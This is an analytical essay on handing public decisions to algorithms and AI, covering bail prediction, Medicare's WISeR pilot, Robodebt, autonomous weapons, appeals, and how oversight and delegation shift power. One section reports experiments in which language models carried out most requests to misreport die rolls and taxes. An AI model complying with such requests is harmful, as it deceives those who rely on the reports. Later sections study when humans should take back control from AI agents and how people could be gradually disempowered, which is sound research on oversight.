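A study of bail in New York City is the best-known evidence that a machine could use public power better than officials do. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues examined arrests from 2008 to 2013. A judge decided whether each defendant would wait for trial at home or in jail. State law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

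Testing the algorithm was difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The researchers relied on differences in leniency among judges who saw similar cases. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was known, and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail until its release rate matched that of stricter judges. They could then compare its results with those of the stricter judges. A further simulation estimated the effect across the city, shown here per 1,000 defendants.

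| Who decides | Jailed | Released but failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 264 | 112 |
| Algorithm, jailing as many people | 264 | 84 |
| Algorithm, allowing as many failures to appear | 153 | 112 |

The algorithm could have cut failures to appear by 24.7 percent or jailing by 41.9 percent. Judges released almost half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56 percent of those released from this group failed to appear.

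On Raz's account, these results give the algorithm a good claim to authority over the judge, because she would do better at her own task by following it. They give weaker support for its authority over the defendant. A man who would have returned to court gains nothing from being jailed by mistake, even if the algorithm's decisions are better on average. The better argument for its authority over him is that, before anyone knows how the algorithm will rank him, he is much less likely to go to jail if it decides.

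The study's weak point is that the algorithm was given one measured aim, while judges may have several. Suppose a judge can release only one of two defendants. The first has a 30 percent risk of not returning to court and is the only parent of a small child. The second has a 25 percent risk and no dependants. The algorithm would jail the first. If the judge rates the harm of a failure to appear at 10 and the harm of separating the child from its parent at 2, releasing the parent has an expected harm of 0.30 × 10 = 3, while jailing the parent and releasing the other defendant has an expected harm of 0.25 × 10 + 2 = 4.5. She therefore releases the parent. By the study's measure, that choice would be an error.

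Kleinberg and colleagues called this problem *omitted-payoff bias*. They checked whether the algorithm's gains came at the expense of other aims and found that it could also reduce rearrests, including for violent crime, and the share of jailed defendants who were Black or Hispanic. This answers the objection for aims that appear in the data. Court records didn't show who had a child at home, so the check could not cover the parent in the example. One can reply that judges were supposed to ignore such things under New York law, but then the dispute is about what should count under the law, which better prediction can't resolve.

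The study was also a simulation. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly after Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

### Reasons that people can contest

Even if the algorithm is more accurate, officials who take away someone's liberty or income owe her reasons that she can contest. Reasons let her show that the agency has confused her with somebody else or that the rule doesn't cover her case, which she can't do with only a risk score of 31 percent. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider such a score when sentencing Eric Loomis, provided it was not decisive, although the company kept its formula secret. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that research on human oversight has concentrated on whether the professional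 judges well and has neglected whether the person being judged can still understand and question the decision.

Defenders of delegation can reply that the reasons people give are often no better than a machine's. A judge may explain a bail decision in one line, and that line may not give her real reason. An agency can also give useful reasons without explaining every calculation. If its letter says that it counted $1,400 of income for March and that the limit is $1,200, the claimant can check the income figure against her payslip.

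This reply works well for decisions that apply published criteria to facts, but badly for predictions about what someone will do. A defendant can correct errors in his criminal record, but he can't disprove that people with similar records often fail to appear in court. The demand for reasons is therefore a much stronger objection to automated bail decisions than to automated eligibility checks.

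### Discretion given to a public office

A second objection is that when a legislature gives discretion to an official, it chooses that office to weigh the considerations. Courts in the common-law tradition generally don't let the official pass the power on. A minister may act through civil servants because they answer to the minister, who answers to parliament, but a vendor's program fits poorly into that chain of accountability.

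The doctrine can hurt the people it should protect if it is applied strictly. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter stating that a lump sum would settle his debt, including interest. A majority of the court held that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest, so he still owed it.

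The usual reply is that a legislature can authorise the delegation itself. Australian social security law treats a decision by an approved computer program as a decision by the department's head. Germany's law on administrative procedure is stricter, permitting fully automated decisions only where a legal provision allows them and an official would have had no discretion or room for evaluation.

The German rule seems the better model because it leaves choices between contested values to people with a mandate to make them. It would allow a program to calculate a pension but not to decide whether a family's hardship justifies an exception. A system trained on past hardship decisions would be a particular problem, since it would apply officials' values, which no legislature had approved.

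### Medicare's WISeR pilot

A current American programme tests both objections. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. A doctor can ask a private technology company for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Neither doctor nor patient can choose a different reviewer.

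CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) allows the company's software to approve a request by itself but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025), updated in May 2026, adds dismissal as another category.

| Result | What the rules require of a clinician |
|---|---|
| Approval | Nothing; the technology may decide alone |
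| Refusal on medical grounds | Review the request and confirm that it fails Medicare's criteria before the refusal goes out |
| Refusal for technical errors or insufficient information | Review, under the 2025 rule on all refusals; the guide lists this ground without repeating the requirement |
| Dismissal, for example for an invalid patient number | No review of medical need |

WISeR therefore uses decision replacement for approvals and decision support for refusals. This division is sensible in principle because the software, acting alone, can waste public money or approve a treatment of little value, but it can't refuse a patient care on medical grounds.

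The arrangement also moves power between organisations. Regional contractors still formally approve or deny Medicare claims in the six states. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the contractors are bound by the technology companies' findings, and that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to those companies. GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the plan to Congress before it took effect, but didn't rule on whether the transfer was lawful. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot.

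The way the companies are paid makes the transfer more troubling. Contractors are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, whereas the technology companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves. According to CMS, a company earns nothing from a refusal that is overturned on resubmission or appeal. That protects patients only if enough of them contest refusals. The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny* cites a limited analysis of insurers in general, in which 7 percent of refusals were appealed and two-thirds of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, about 953 of every 1,000 refusals would stand. Reversals may be more common in WISeR, where doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records and published them in September 2026. It found that poor quality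 scores reduce the companies' payments by only 5 to 10 percent.

### How often WISeR refuses care

CMS has published no comprehensive figures. In June 2026, members of Congress sent it a letter asking for each state's refusal and appeal rates (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Becker's) quotes their complaint that the lack of data prevented proper oversight. The records EFF obtained show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved.

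The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) reports a Washington Post analysis, cited in the foundation's lawsuit, which found that 62 percent of requests in Texas were approved initially and 84 percent after human review. The national figure for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, was 92 percent. People therefore approved about 58 percent of the Texas requests that had failed at first. If the initial approvals were the software's own, clinicians overruled it on most of the requests it hadn't approved, and human review was an important check. If clinicians had already signed the initial refusals, as the rules require, more than half of those refusals were reversed on a second review. It is unclear from the summary which happened, and the two readings have opposite implications for the value of the clinician's signature.

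No appeal rate for WISeR is public. Undark (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage plans overturned 81 percent of the refusals that people appealed in 2024. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower. Still, the figure suggests that many patients who didn't appeal would have won.

The pilot has reduced treatment. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that over the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent and the other covered services by 19.5 percent compared with the other states. Applying Raz's test requires knowing whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, and Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they can't yet tell.

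WISeR did badly at first at giving reasons for refusals. CMS requires every refusal letter to contain a detailed explanation and instructions for discussing the case with a clinician. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes warnings in which CMS complained of blank or incomplete letters from Virtix and found in late February that Zyter, the Arizona company, had sent no decision letters at all. Zyter replied that the problems were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews, but patients can't contest refusals they haven't received.

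It is unclear how much of this has to do with AI. EFF's records show that Innovaccer, the Ohio company, told CMS it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. In Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, an unnamed engineer says that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the AI plays little or no role, which conflicts with GAO's account of who decides. WISeR is therefore poor evidence about how accurately AI judges medical need, but it is better evidence about delegation, because giving the decision to a company that earns money from refusals would be a problem even if the company used clerks instead of AI.

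### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, a much simpler program, did far more harm. The government expanded it rapidly in 2016. It looked for people who had received too much in welfare benefits by comparing the income they had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where it lacked details, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her annual income was A$26,000, which the program averaged to A$1,000 a fortnight. So she appeared to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits, although she had reported everything correctly. The agency then left it to her to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

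The government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

The automated scheme caused harm by applying a rule that the law didn't support, on a huge scale, while making people prove their innocence. Human staff had previously checked about 20,000 cases a year, and the scheme could start that many in a week. None of this was specific to AI, since the program didn't learn or predict anything and followed a rule that anyone could have explained in a sentence.

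A good AI model might have improved such a scheme by recognising irregular work and sending those cases to a person. But crude averaging made the debts easier to challenge, because lawyers could show that the same unlawful step lay behind every one. If a learned model had produced 433,000 wrong debts for slightly different reasons, each person might have had to challenge their debt alone. The case for legal authorisation and contestable reasons applies to both kinds of program, but reasons are harder to get from a learned model.

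### Killing

A third objection is that some acts require a human decision no matter how accurate the machine is, and killing is the clearest candidate. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have power over life and death because they lack morality and mortality. On this view, a person who kills must at least be able to understand what she is doing and hold back, whereas a machine that selects a man as a target only matches him to a pattern.

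The roboticist Ronald Arkin has replied that machines might follow the laws of war better than soldiers, because they don't act from fear or revenge. If soldiers would kill ten civilians in an operation and a machine would kill five, insisting on a human decision means five more deaths, and it is hard to believe that those five people would have preferred to be killed by a person.

Raz's exception for matters that people should decide for themselves doesn't support the objection to letting a machine decide whether to attack, because the decision isn't the target's whether a person or a machine makes it. The objection must depend on what the attacker owes the target. People who accept that duty will disagree with people who consider only the number of deaths, even if they agree on every fact.

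Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* (2026) reports the International Committee of the Red Cross's point that a fighter's status can change within seconds. The law protects him once he throws down his weapon and surrenders, and recognising this may require understanding a gesture in its context. The Red Cross wants to ban weapons that target people autonomously and weapons whose effects are unpredictable. It would restrict the rest by type of target, area and duration, and require a way to switch them off. A system that shoots down incoming missiles could remain legal under those rules. It doesn't have to recognise surrender, and a person may be too slow to stop the missiles.

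American policy allows autonomous weapons to attack without a person approving each target. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 version, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that judgment can consist of deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. In the terms used for medicine, the directive permits decision replacement with a person over the loop.

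International rules for autonomous weapons are still some way off. On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years drafting them, and will decide only afterwards whether they are binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate is to "develop" a text because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". According to Al Bayan, about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing law is enough. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* explains that the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

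### A human decision or a human appeal

Outside war, the usual proposal is to give people a right to a human decision, as Article 22 of the GDPR partly does. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argued against such a general right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He thought a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better, since a human decision can be less accurate and just as hard to explain.

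In a hypothetical example, a program decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 5 percent wrong, while officials would get 8 percent wrong. For simplicity, every mistake is a wrongful refusal, and reviewers correct 80 percent of the mistakes that are appealed.

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Program decides alone | 500 |
| Official decides every claim | 800 |
| Official signs whatever the program recommends | 500 |
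| Program decides, and 30 percent of those wrongly refused appeal | 380 |
| Program decides, and 7 percent of those wrongly refused appeal | 472 |

The official here is less accurate than the machine, so a right to a human decision makes outcomes worse if she really decides. The right changes nothing if she only signs the machine's decision. If claimants could choose, it would also attract some people whose claims deserve to fail, because they have a better chance with the less accurate decision-maker.

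A right to a human appeal brings people in where they are most likely to help. The claimant knows facts that the program lacks and has pointed to a particular mistake, so the reviewer has more information than an official who approves every file in a queue. The reviewer still needs access to the reasons for the decision and the power to reverse it, and will make some mistakes. If 400 people with bad claims also appealed and the reviewer wrongly accepted 10 percent of them, the number of errors would rise from 380 to 420.

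The benefit depends heavily on how many people appeal. People who are ill, poor or afraid of officials may not appeal, so an agency should also review a random sample of uncontested refusals.

The timing of an appeal also matters. In WISeR, a doctor can resubmit a refused request, but the formal Medicare appeal becomes available only after she has treated the patient and Medicare has denied the claim. Someone must therefore risk having to pay for the treatment before appealing, and a patient in pain may go without it. The problem would grow if the pilot expanded to the urgent services that a 2025 planning document mentions, including cancer treatment and air ambulances. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court addressed a similar problem by requiring states to offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. An agency that automates refusals could follow the same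 principle by continuing a benefit until a human has heard the appeal.

An appeal is a poor substitute for a check beforehand when the harm can't be paused while the appeal is heard. A defendant wrongly jailed on Monday may lose his job by the time a judge hears him on Thursday, so he needs a prompt hearing. A man whom an autonomous weapon mistakes for a fighter can't appeal at all, so human judgment can help him only before the weapon fires.

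## Who gains power when human deciders are removed

An appeal lets someone challenge a decision but doesn't change who controls the system that made it. When hundreds of officials decide cases, each holds a little power. A system that replaces them moves that power to the people who write its rules, the company that built it and anyone who can give it instructions.

### From the counter to the design office

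*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes an early example, Dutch student grants. Officials originally decided what each student received. They gave women less because women could supposedly sew their own clothes, and a department head once refused a student he had seen arrive by car. By the early 1980s a computer proposed each decision and officials mostly pressed a button to accept it. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided.

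Traffic fines changed in a similar way. A police officer, a prosecutor or a judge used to be able to let a speeding driver off. From 1990, cameras recorded most offences and a central agency sent out fixed fines. A prosecutor could no longer reduce the fine when a road sign had been missing.

Bovens and Zouridis call the old arrangement a *street-level bureaucracy* and the final one a *system-level bureaucracy*, in which software handles routine cases from start to finish. Discretion moves to the designers, who have to turn vague legal terms into exact instructions. When the student grants office programmed its rules on travel expenses, for example, the designers' interpretation applied to every student until a court rejected it.

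*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that a computer decided 77 percent of Dutch child benefit cases in 2014 and about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Ministers and senior managers kept formal authority over the software. At the traffic fines agency, however, a small group of developers in a separate building proposed most changes and in practice steered much of the system's development. The study also cites research suggesting that some discretion is hidden rather than removed, because staff can still influence a result through the information they enter.

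### Which technologies centralise

Computers can move decisions down a hierarchy as well as up. *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, by Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, starts from *management by exception*, in which workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest to a superior. Technology that helps workers find answers should therefore let them decide more for themselves, while technology that makes it easier to ask the superior should pass more decisions up.

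Suppose each nurse in a clinic faces one problem an hour, and a physician spends 15 minutes on every problem passed up to her. If nurses solve 80 percent themselves, one physician can support 20 nurses. A reference program that lets nurses solve 90 percent would let her support 40, and the nurses would decide more cases themselves. A messaging system that halves the physician's time per problem could also let her support 40. But with that system, the clinic might hire less experienced nurses who pass up 40 percent of problems. The physician would then still support 20 nurses, but she would decide 40 percent of their cases instead of 20 percent.

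Data on manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries fit the theory. Design software for production workers and planning software for plant managers were associated with more autonomy, while data networks were associated with less. The result for data networks held when Bloom and colleagues used differences in telephone and data costs between countries to better test whether the networks caused the lower autonomy.

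These factories predate modern AI, so applying the result to AI is an inference. An AI that advises a nurse resembles the reference program. An AI that head office runs to decide in the nurse's place resembles an extreme form of communication technology, because head office can apply its answer to every case with almost no effort. The same model could therefore spread power or concentrate it, depending on whether the nurse may depart from its answer.

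Fewer managers may also hold the power that remains. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) derives conditions under which firms that adopt AI have fewer layers of management and more subordinates per manager. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) predicts that the number of subordinates per manager eventually stops growing if the decisions left to managers take as long as before. A manager who works 40 hours a week and spends two hours on each subordinate can supervise 20. If AI removes 90 minutes of routine work per subordinate, she can supervise 80. She can supervise more only if AI also takes over decisions that fill the remaining half hour.

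### Exceptions

Replacing many officials with one system makes treatment more equal, because decisions no longer depend on what an individual official happens to notice, such as whether an applicant has a car. But the system also applies the law without regard to unforeseen circumstances, which Bovens and Zouridis call digital rigidity. *Digital discretion*, Busch and Henriksen's review of 44 articles, similarly concluded that automation can strengthen ethical and democratic values in public services but weaken professional and relational ones.

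An invented example suggests how to weigh the good that officials' discretion does against the harm. Of 100,000 students, 1,000 have circumstances the law didn't foresee, and a strict reading would wrongly cost each of them €5,000. Officials with discretion help 600 of them, but through whim or prejudice they also underpay 3,000 other students by €200 each.

| Arrangement | Students wrongly treated | Total loss |
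|---|---|---|
| Officials with discretion | 3,400 | €2.6 million |
| Software without exceptions | 1,000 | €5.0 million |
| Software, with a hardship clause that helps half of those who need it | 500 | €2.5 million |

The software makes far fewer mistakes but does more harm, because its mistakes affect people in unusual trouble. A *hardship clause*, which lets people ask a human for an exception to the rule, removes this disadvantage only because it reaches half of these people. If it reached a quarter, the loss would be €3.75 million.

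Bovens and Zouridis recommend such clauses. They also recommend that parliament review how an agency turns a law into software, and that the public have access to the decision rules. Publishing the rules works well when they are a list of conditions, but a trained model has no such list. It may not work for old software either. By the time of the 2020 study, even the agencies' own IT experts could not separate the rules for child benefit and income tax from the rest of the programs.

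### Refusals

Officials can also refuse an order. Suppose a minister tells a benefits agency to stop payments illegally, and each official needed to carry out the order has a 5 percent chance of refusing and reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 92 percent if the order needs 50 officials, but 14 percent if it needs three engineers. This assumes they decide independently, whereas real officials watch what their colleagues do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points to aviation research on the *authority gradient*, a gap in standing so large that junior staff don't voice their concerns.

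An official's power to refuse can also do harm. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences after the US Supreme Court had ruled that same-sex couples could marry. Automated licensing would have served those couples better. The argument for keeping people who can refuse is that an unlawful order from the top of government can harm everyone at once, while one obstructive clerk harms the people she serves, and a court can overrule her.

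Complaints are a weaker check than refusals. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of her department in early 2017 that Robodebt was producing false debts. Because the agency didn't need her cooperation, it kept raising debts from averaged income until November 2019.

### Asking a machine to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether machines refuse requests less often than people do, and whether people ask for worse things when a machine will do them. In the first experiment, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned 1 to 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while the rest had to delegate the reporting to a simple program. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

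| How the person reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

According to the paper, this is because people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Someone writing a rule has to state that a 2 should become a 6, but someone turning a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program. Similarly, a minister might hesitate to order officials to reject eligible claimants, but still set a program the goal of cutting payments by 5 percent.

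The 15 percent figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so 14 percent of people choosing at random would have counted as honest. But Köbis and colleagues got the same main results when they analysed the size of the reported rolls, so the direction of the effect seems sound.

The later experiments compared human and machine agents that received written instructions. In the die-roll task, people were no more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask another person. In a tax task, where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, they wanted machines to declare 82.9 percent of income, slightly less than the 85.0 percent they wanted human agents to declare.

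The agents themselves differed much more. Human agents carried out about 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models carried out about 60 to 95 percent. At those rates, replacing human agents with models would increase full cheating even if people requested it no more often.

Warnings reduced cheating, but in the die-roll task three of the four models still mostly cheated unless an explicit ban on misreporting followed the user's instruction. An agency can add such a ban only for misconduct it has thought of, and an official who wants the misconduct won't add it. The models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) date from 2024 or earlier, so cheating rates may be very different now. The human agents were strangers working online for small sums. An official who could lose her job might refuse less often than they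 did, although she would also have support from colleagues, a union and the law.

### The vendor's values

If the model is the last party able to refuse, much depends on who decides what it refuses. *Behavioural feasible set*, by Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements, argues that for most organisations the vendor decides. The vendor trains the model towards values such as safety and honesty. The customer can change the model's instructions but not its training, which limits the customer to recommendations within a certain distance of the model's default.

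The paper measures that distance with a standard formula for how far apart two probability distributions are. If a model picks one of two options with probability p by default, reaching the point where it is indifferent requires a distance of at least

½ ln(0.5/p) + ½ ln(0.5/(1 − p))

This is 0.51 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.99, so a strong default is much harder to overturn. Nobody outside a vendor can see how far its training allows a model to move, so Park tested the models' behaviour on 20 business dilemmas. In each, one option fitted typical vendor values and the other served a legitimate business aim. In one dilemma, contamination at a food plant was below the legal limit but rising, and the company could either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source.

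Each model answered each dilemma 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three pressures: shareholders' demands, a financial crisis and competition. A reversal occurred when a model favoured the vendor-aligned option with neutral wording but chose the other option more than half the time under pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured the vendor-aligned option by default | Reversals under pressure |
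|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before value training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after value training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two commercial models never reversed on physical safety or honesty. On harm to third parties, GPT reversed in 78 percent of tests and Claude in 11 percent, so the choice of vendor partly determines which trade-offs can still be changed.

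In a second study, the two versions of Llama ranked the interests of five groups in business decisions. Before value training, Llama put shareholders first in 69 percent of answers and customers first in 8 percent. After training, it put shareholders first in 28 percent and customers first in 42 percent. Its rankings were almost as far from equal weighting as before, so the training had replaced one set of priorities with another. An organisation that bought a model without running such a test would not know which priorities the model had.

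The comparison between the Llama versions is the best evidence that training causes the rigidity, but it overstates the size of the effect. The untrained model's choices were split almost evenly, and a model that really picks an option 58 percent of the time will, by chance, pick it in fewer than half of 50 answers about one time in ten. The models were also small, and the prompts were simple.

A more basic limitation is that none of the prompts contained a decision by the organisation. Each described some pressure and included the question "What should we do?" A model can give the same cautious advice every time and still carry out a clear policy when given one. This may be why Park found models hard to influence while Köbis and colleagues found them too obedient, although the two studies also used different models. Park's experiment supports the claim that vendors shape advice, but gives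 much weaker support to the claim that an organisation can't get a different decision.

The rigidity can also protect people. A model that keeps recommending a halt at the food plant, whatever shareholders want, does what a good safety officer would do. But citizens can't vote out a vendor, and the vendor's next update may change what the model recommends. Park suggests repeating the tests after every update and negotiating contractual rights over a model's values. An organisation with enough expertise could also train an open model itself, which would move the power back to its own designers.

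### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI does the work, that reason weakens. People might keep the vote, but it might matter less because the state's income and its power to enforce decisions would no longer depend on them.

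People can lose power to AI without any machine rebelling. Each agency or company replaces people because the replacement is cheaper or better, and those that hold back fall behind. As people lose influence in one area, they also lose it in others, for example when firms that profit from AI fund lobbying against limits on it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI faithful to its operator isn't enough to prevent this, because the operators themselves are under pressure to compete.

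The best reply is that institutions already serve many people whose work they don't need. Retired people receive pensions and health care largely because they vote and have legal rights. If AI made a country much richer, people could use the same rights to claim a share of the wealth. AI systems that faithfully served ordinary citizens could also help them notice when an institution was failing them.

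Pensioners, however, live in states that still depend on other people's work, and most have relatives who do it. Oil states are a closer comparison, because their governments can fund themselves from oil instead of taxing their citizens. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, while many other oil states are autocracies. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth hinders democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no such effect when they followed countries over long periods. Even oil states need human soldiers and police, so they are only a partial test of the argument.

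The reply is convincing for countries whose courts and elections are strong when the change begins. It also implies that people should secure their rights to income and a say in government while employers and governments still need them, because they will have less to bargain with afterwards.

### Why a revocable delegation can become permanent

Formally, an agency can nearly always hand a machine's decisions back to people. Utah can cancel Doctronic's pilot at any time, and physicians could easily absorb the few thousand requests it has handled. The Dutch tax office would find this much harder. If an official needed 15 minutes per return, the 9.9 million returns its computer decides each year would take about 2.5 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 1,550 people.

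The office could not hire all the officials it needs at once, because someone has to train them. By the same arithmetic, about 170 officials handle the returns that are not automated. If each could train four newcomers a year, the office would have about 850 officials after one year and would reach the number it needs during the second. An office that had automated every return would have no officials handling returns who could train newcomers, and its supervisors would have lost skill because they no longer practise.

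Other organisations also come to depend on the machine's output. The Dutch tax office passes its income figures to agencies that use them to decide benefits. Zouridis and colleagues found that the systems they studied could not delete a decision that an agency had withdrawn. Staff could only add a note that it was wrong, so another agency might keep using it.

Speed creates a similar dependence. Once customers expect a loan decision in ten seconds, a lender that returns to human decisions taking two days will lose them to competitors. A vendor can exploit such dependence. If leaving would cost an agency €50 million, the vendor can raise its price by nearly that much before leaving becomes cheaper.

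Park describes a subtler form of dependence. Managers may prefer to delegate the decisions they argue about most, because the model's answer ends the argument. Over time they may become less able to settle these disagreements themselves. This is speculation, because the experiments didn't study organisations over time.

### When to hand over and when to take back

Staged delegation is meant to prevent this by letting authority grow only as evidence comes in. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, the organisation blends the AI's recommendation with that of an independently tested process:

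final decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × tested process's recommendation

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the AI would put 80 percent of a fund in shares and the tested process would put in 40 percent. If α is 0.25, the fund puts in 50 percent. The weight depends on how reliable the AI has proved, how uncertain and unstable the organisation's picture of the world is, and how serious a mistake would be. The AI's stated confidence is recorded, but it isn't enough to give the AI authority.

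In simulations, this policy did better than five simpler ones when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was always poor, a simpler rule that moved quickly towards the tested process did better. Yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to renew a prescription, can't be divided, so for these α would have to become the share or type of cases the AI decides.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, study the opposite step. They assume that an AI agent's errors cluster because an early mistake causes others in the agent's later work. If each error causes 0.8 further errors on average, one mistake leads to a total of 5 errors, including the first, since 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If checking halves that average to 0.4, the total falls to about 1.7. A human therefore has reason to take control after recent errors, even if the work looks fine, and to hand it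 back after a period with few errors.

Two sets of records from AI agents gave some support to the assumption. In both, models that took account of earlier errors predicted later ones better than models that didn't. Yan and colleagues then trained a program in a simulation to decide when a person should be in control. In runs that began with the AI in charge, the person's share of the time changed as follows:

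| What changed | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency of errors to cause more errors (0.5 or 1.5 times the standard value) | 0.9% | 73.6% |
| Fixed cost of human control (0.75 or 1.25 times the standard value) | 76.0% | 13.7% |

The second row implies that if people become slower and more expensive as they lose practice, the same policy will call on them less, and they will lose even more practice. Raising the fee for each handover also made the program more likely to stay with whichever side had started in control. An organisation that expects handovers to be expensive should therefore consider carefully which side starts in control.

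Both models assume conditions that delegation can destroy. The first assumes that a tested alternative to the AI is always available, and the second that the person is reliable, sees errors promptly and reduces them by checking. The second model also lets the controller choose only how likely a handover is at each moment, so it doesn't cover emergencies that need an immediate stop. A real organisation would have to pay for the alternative every year, even when it isn't used. For the Dutch tax office, that could mean giving officials a random share of ordinary returns as well as the suspicious ones. Each extra 1 percent of the returns now decided by computer would occupy about 15 people, and a finance ministry looking for savings might well consider those staff unnecessary.
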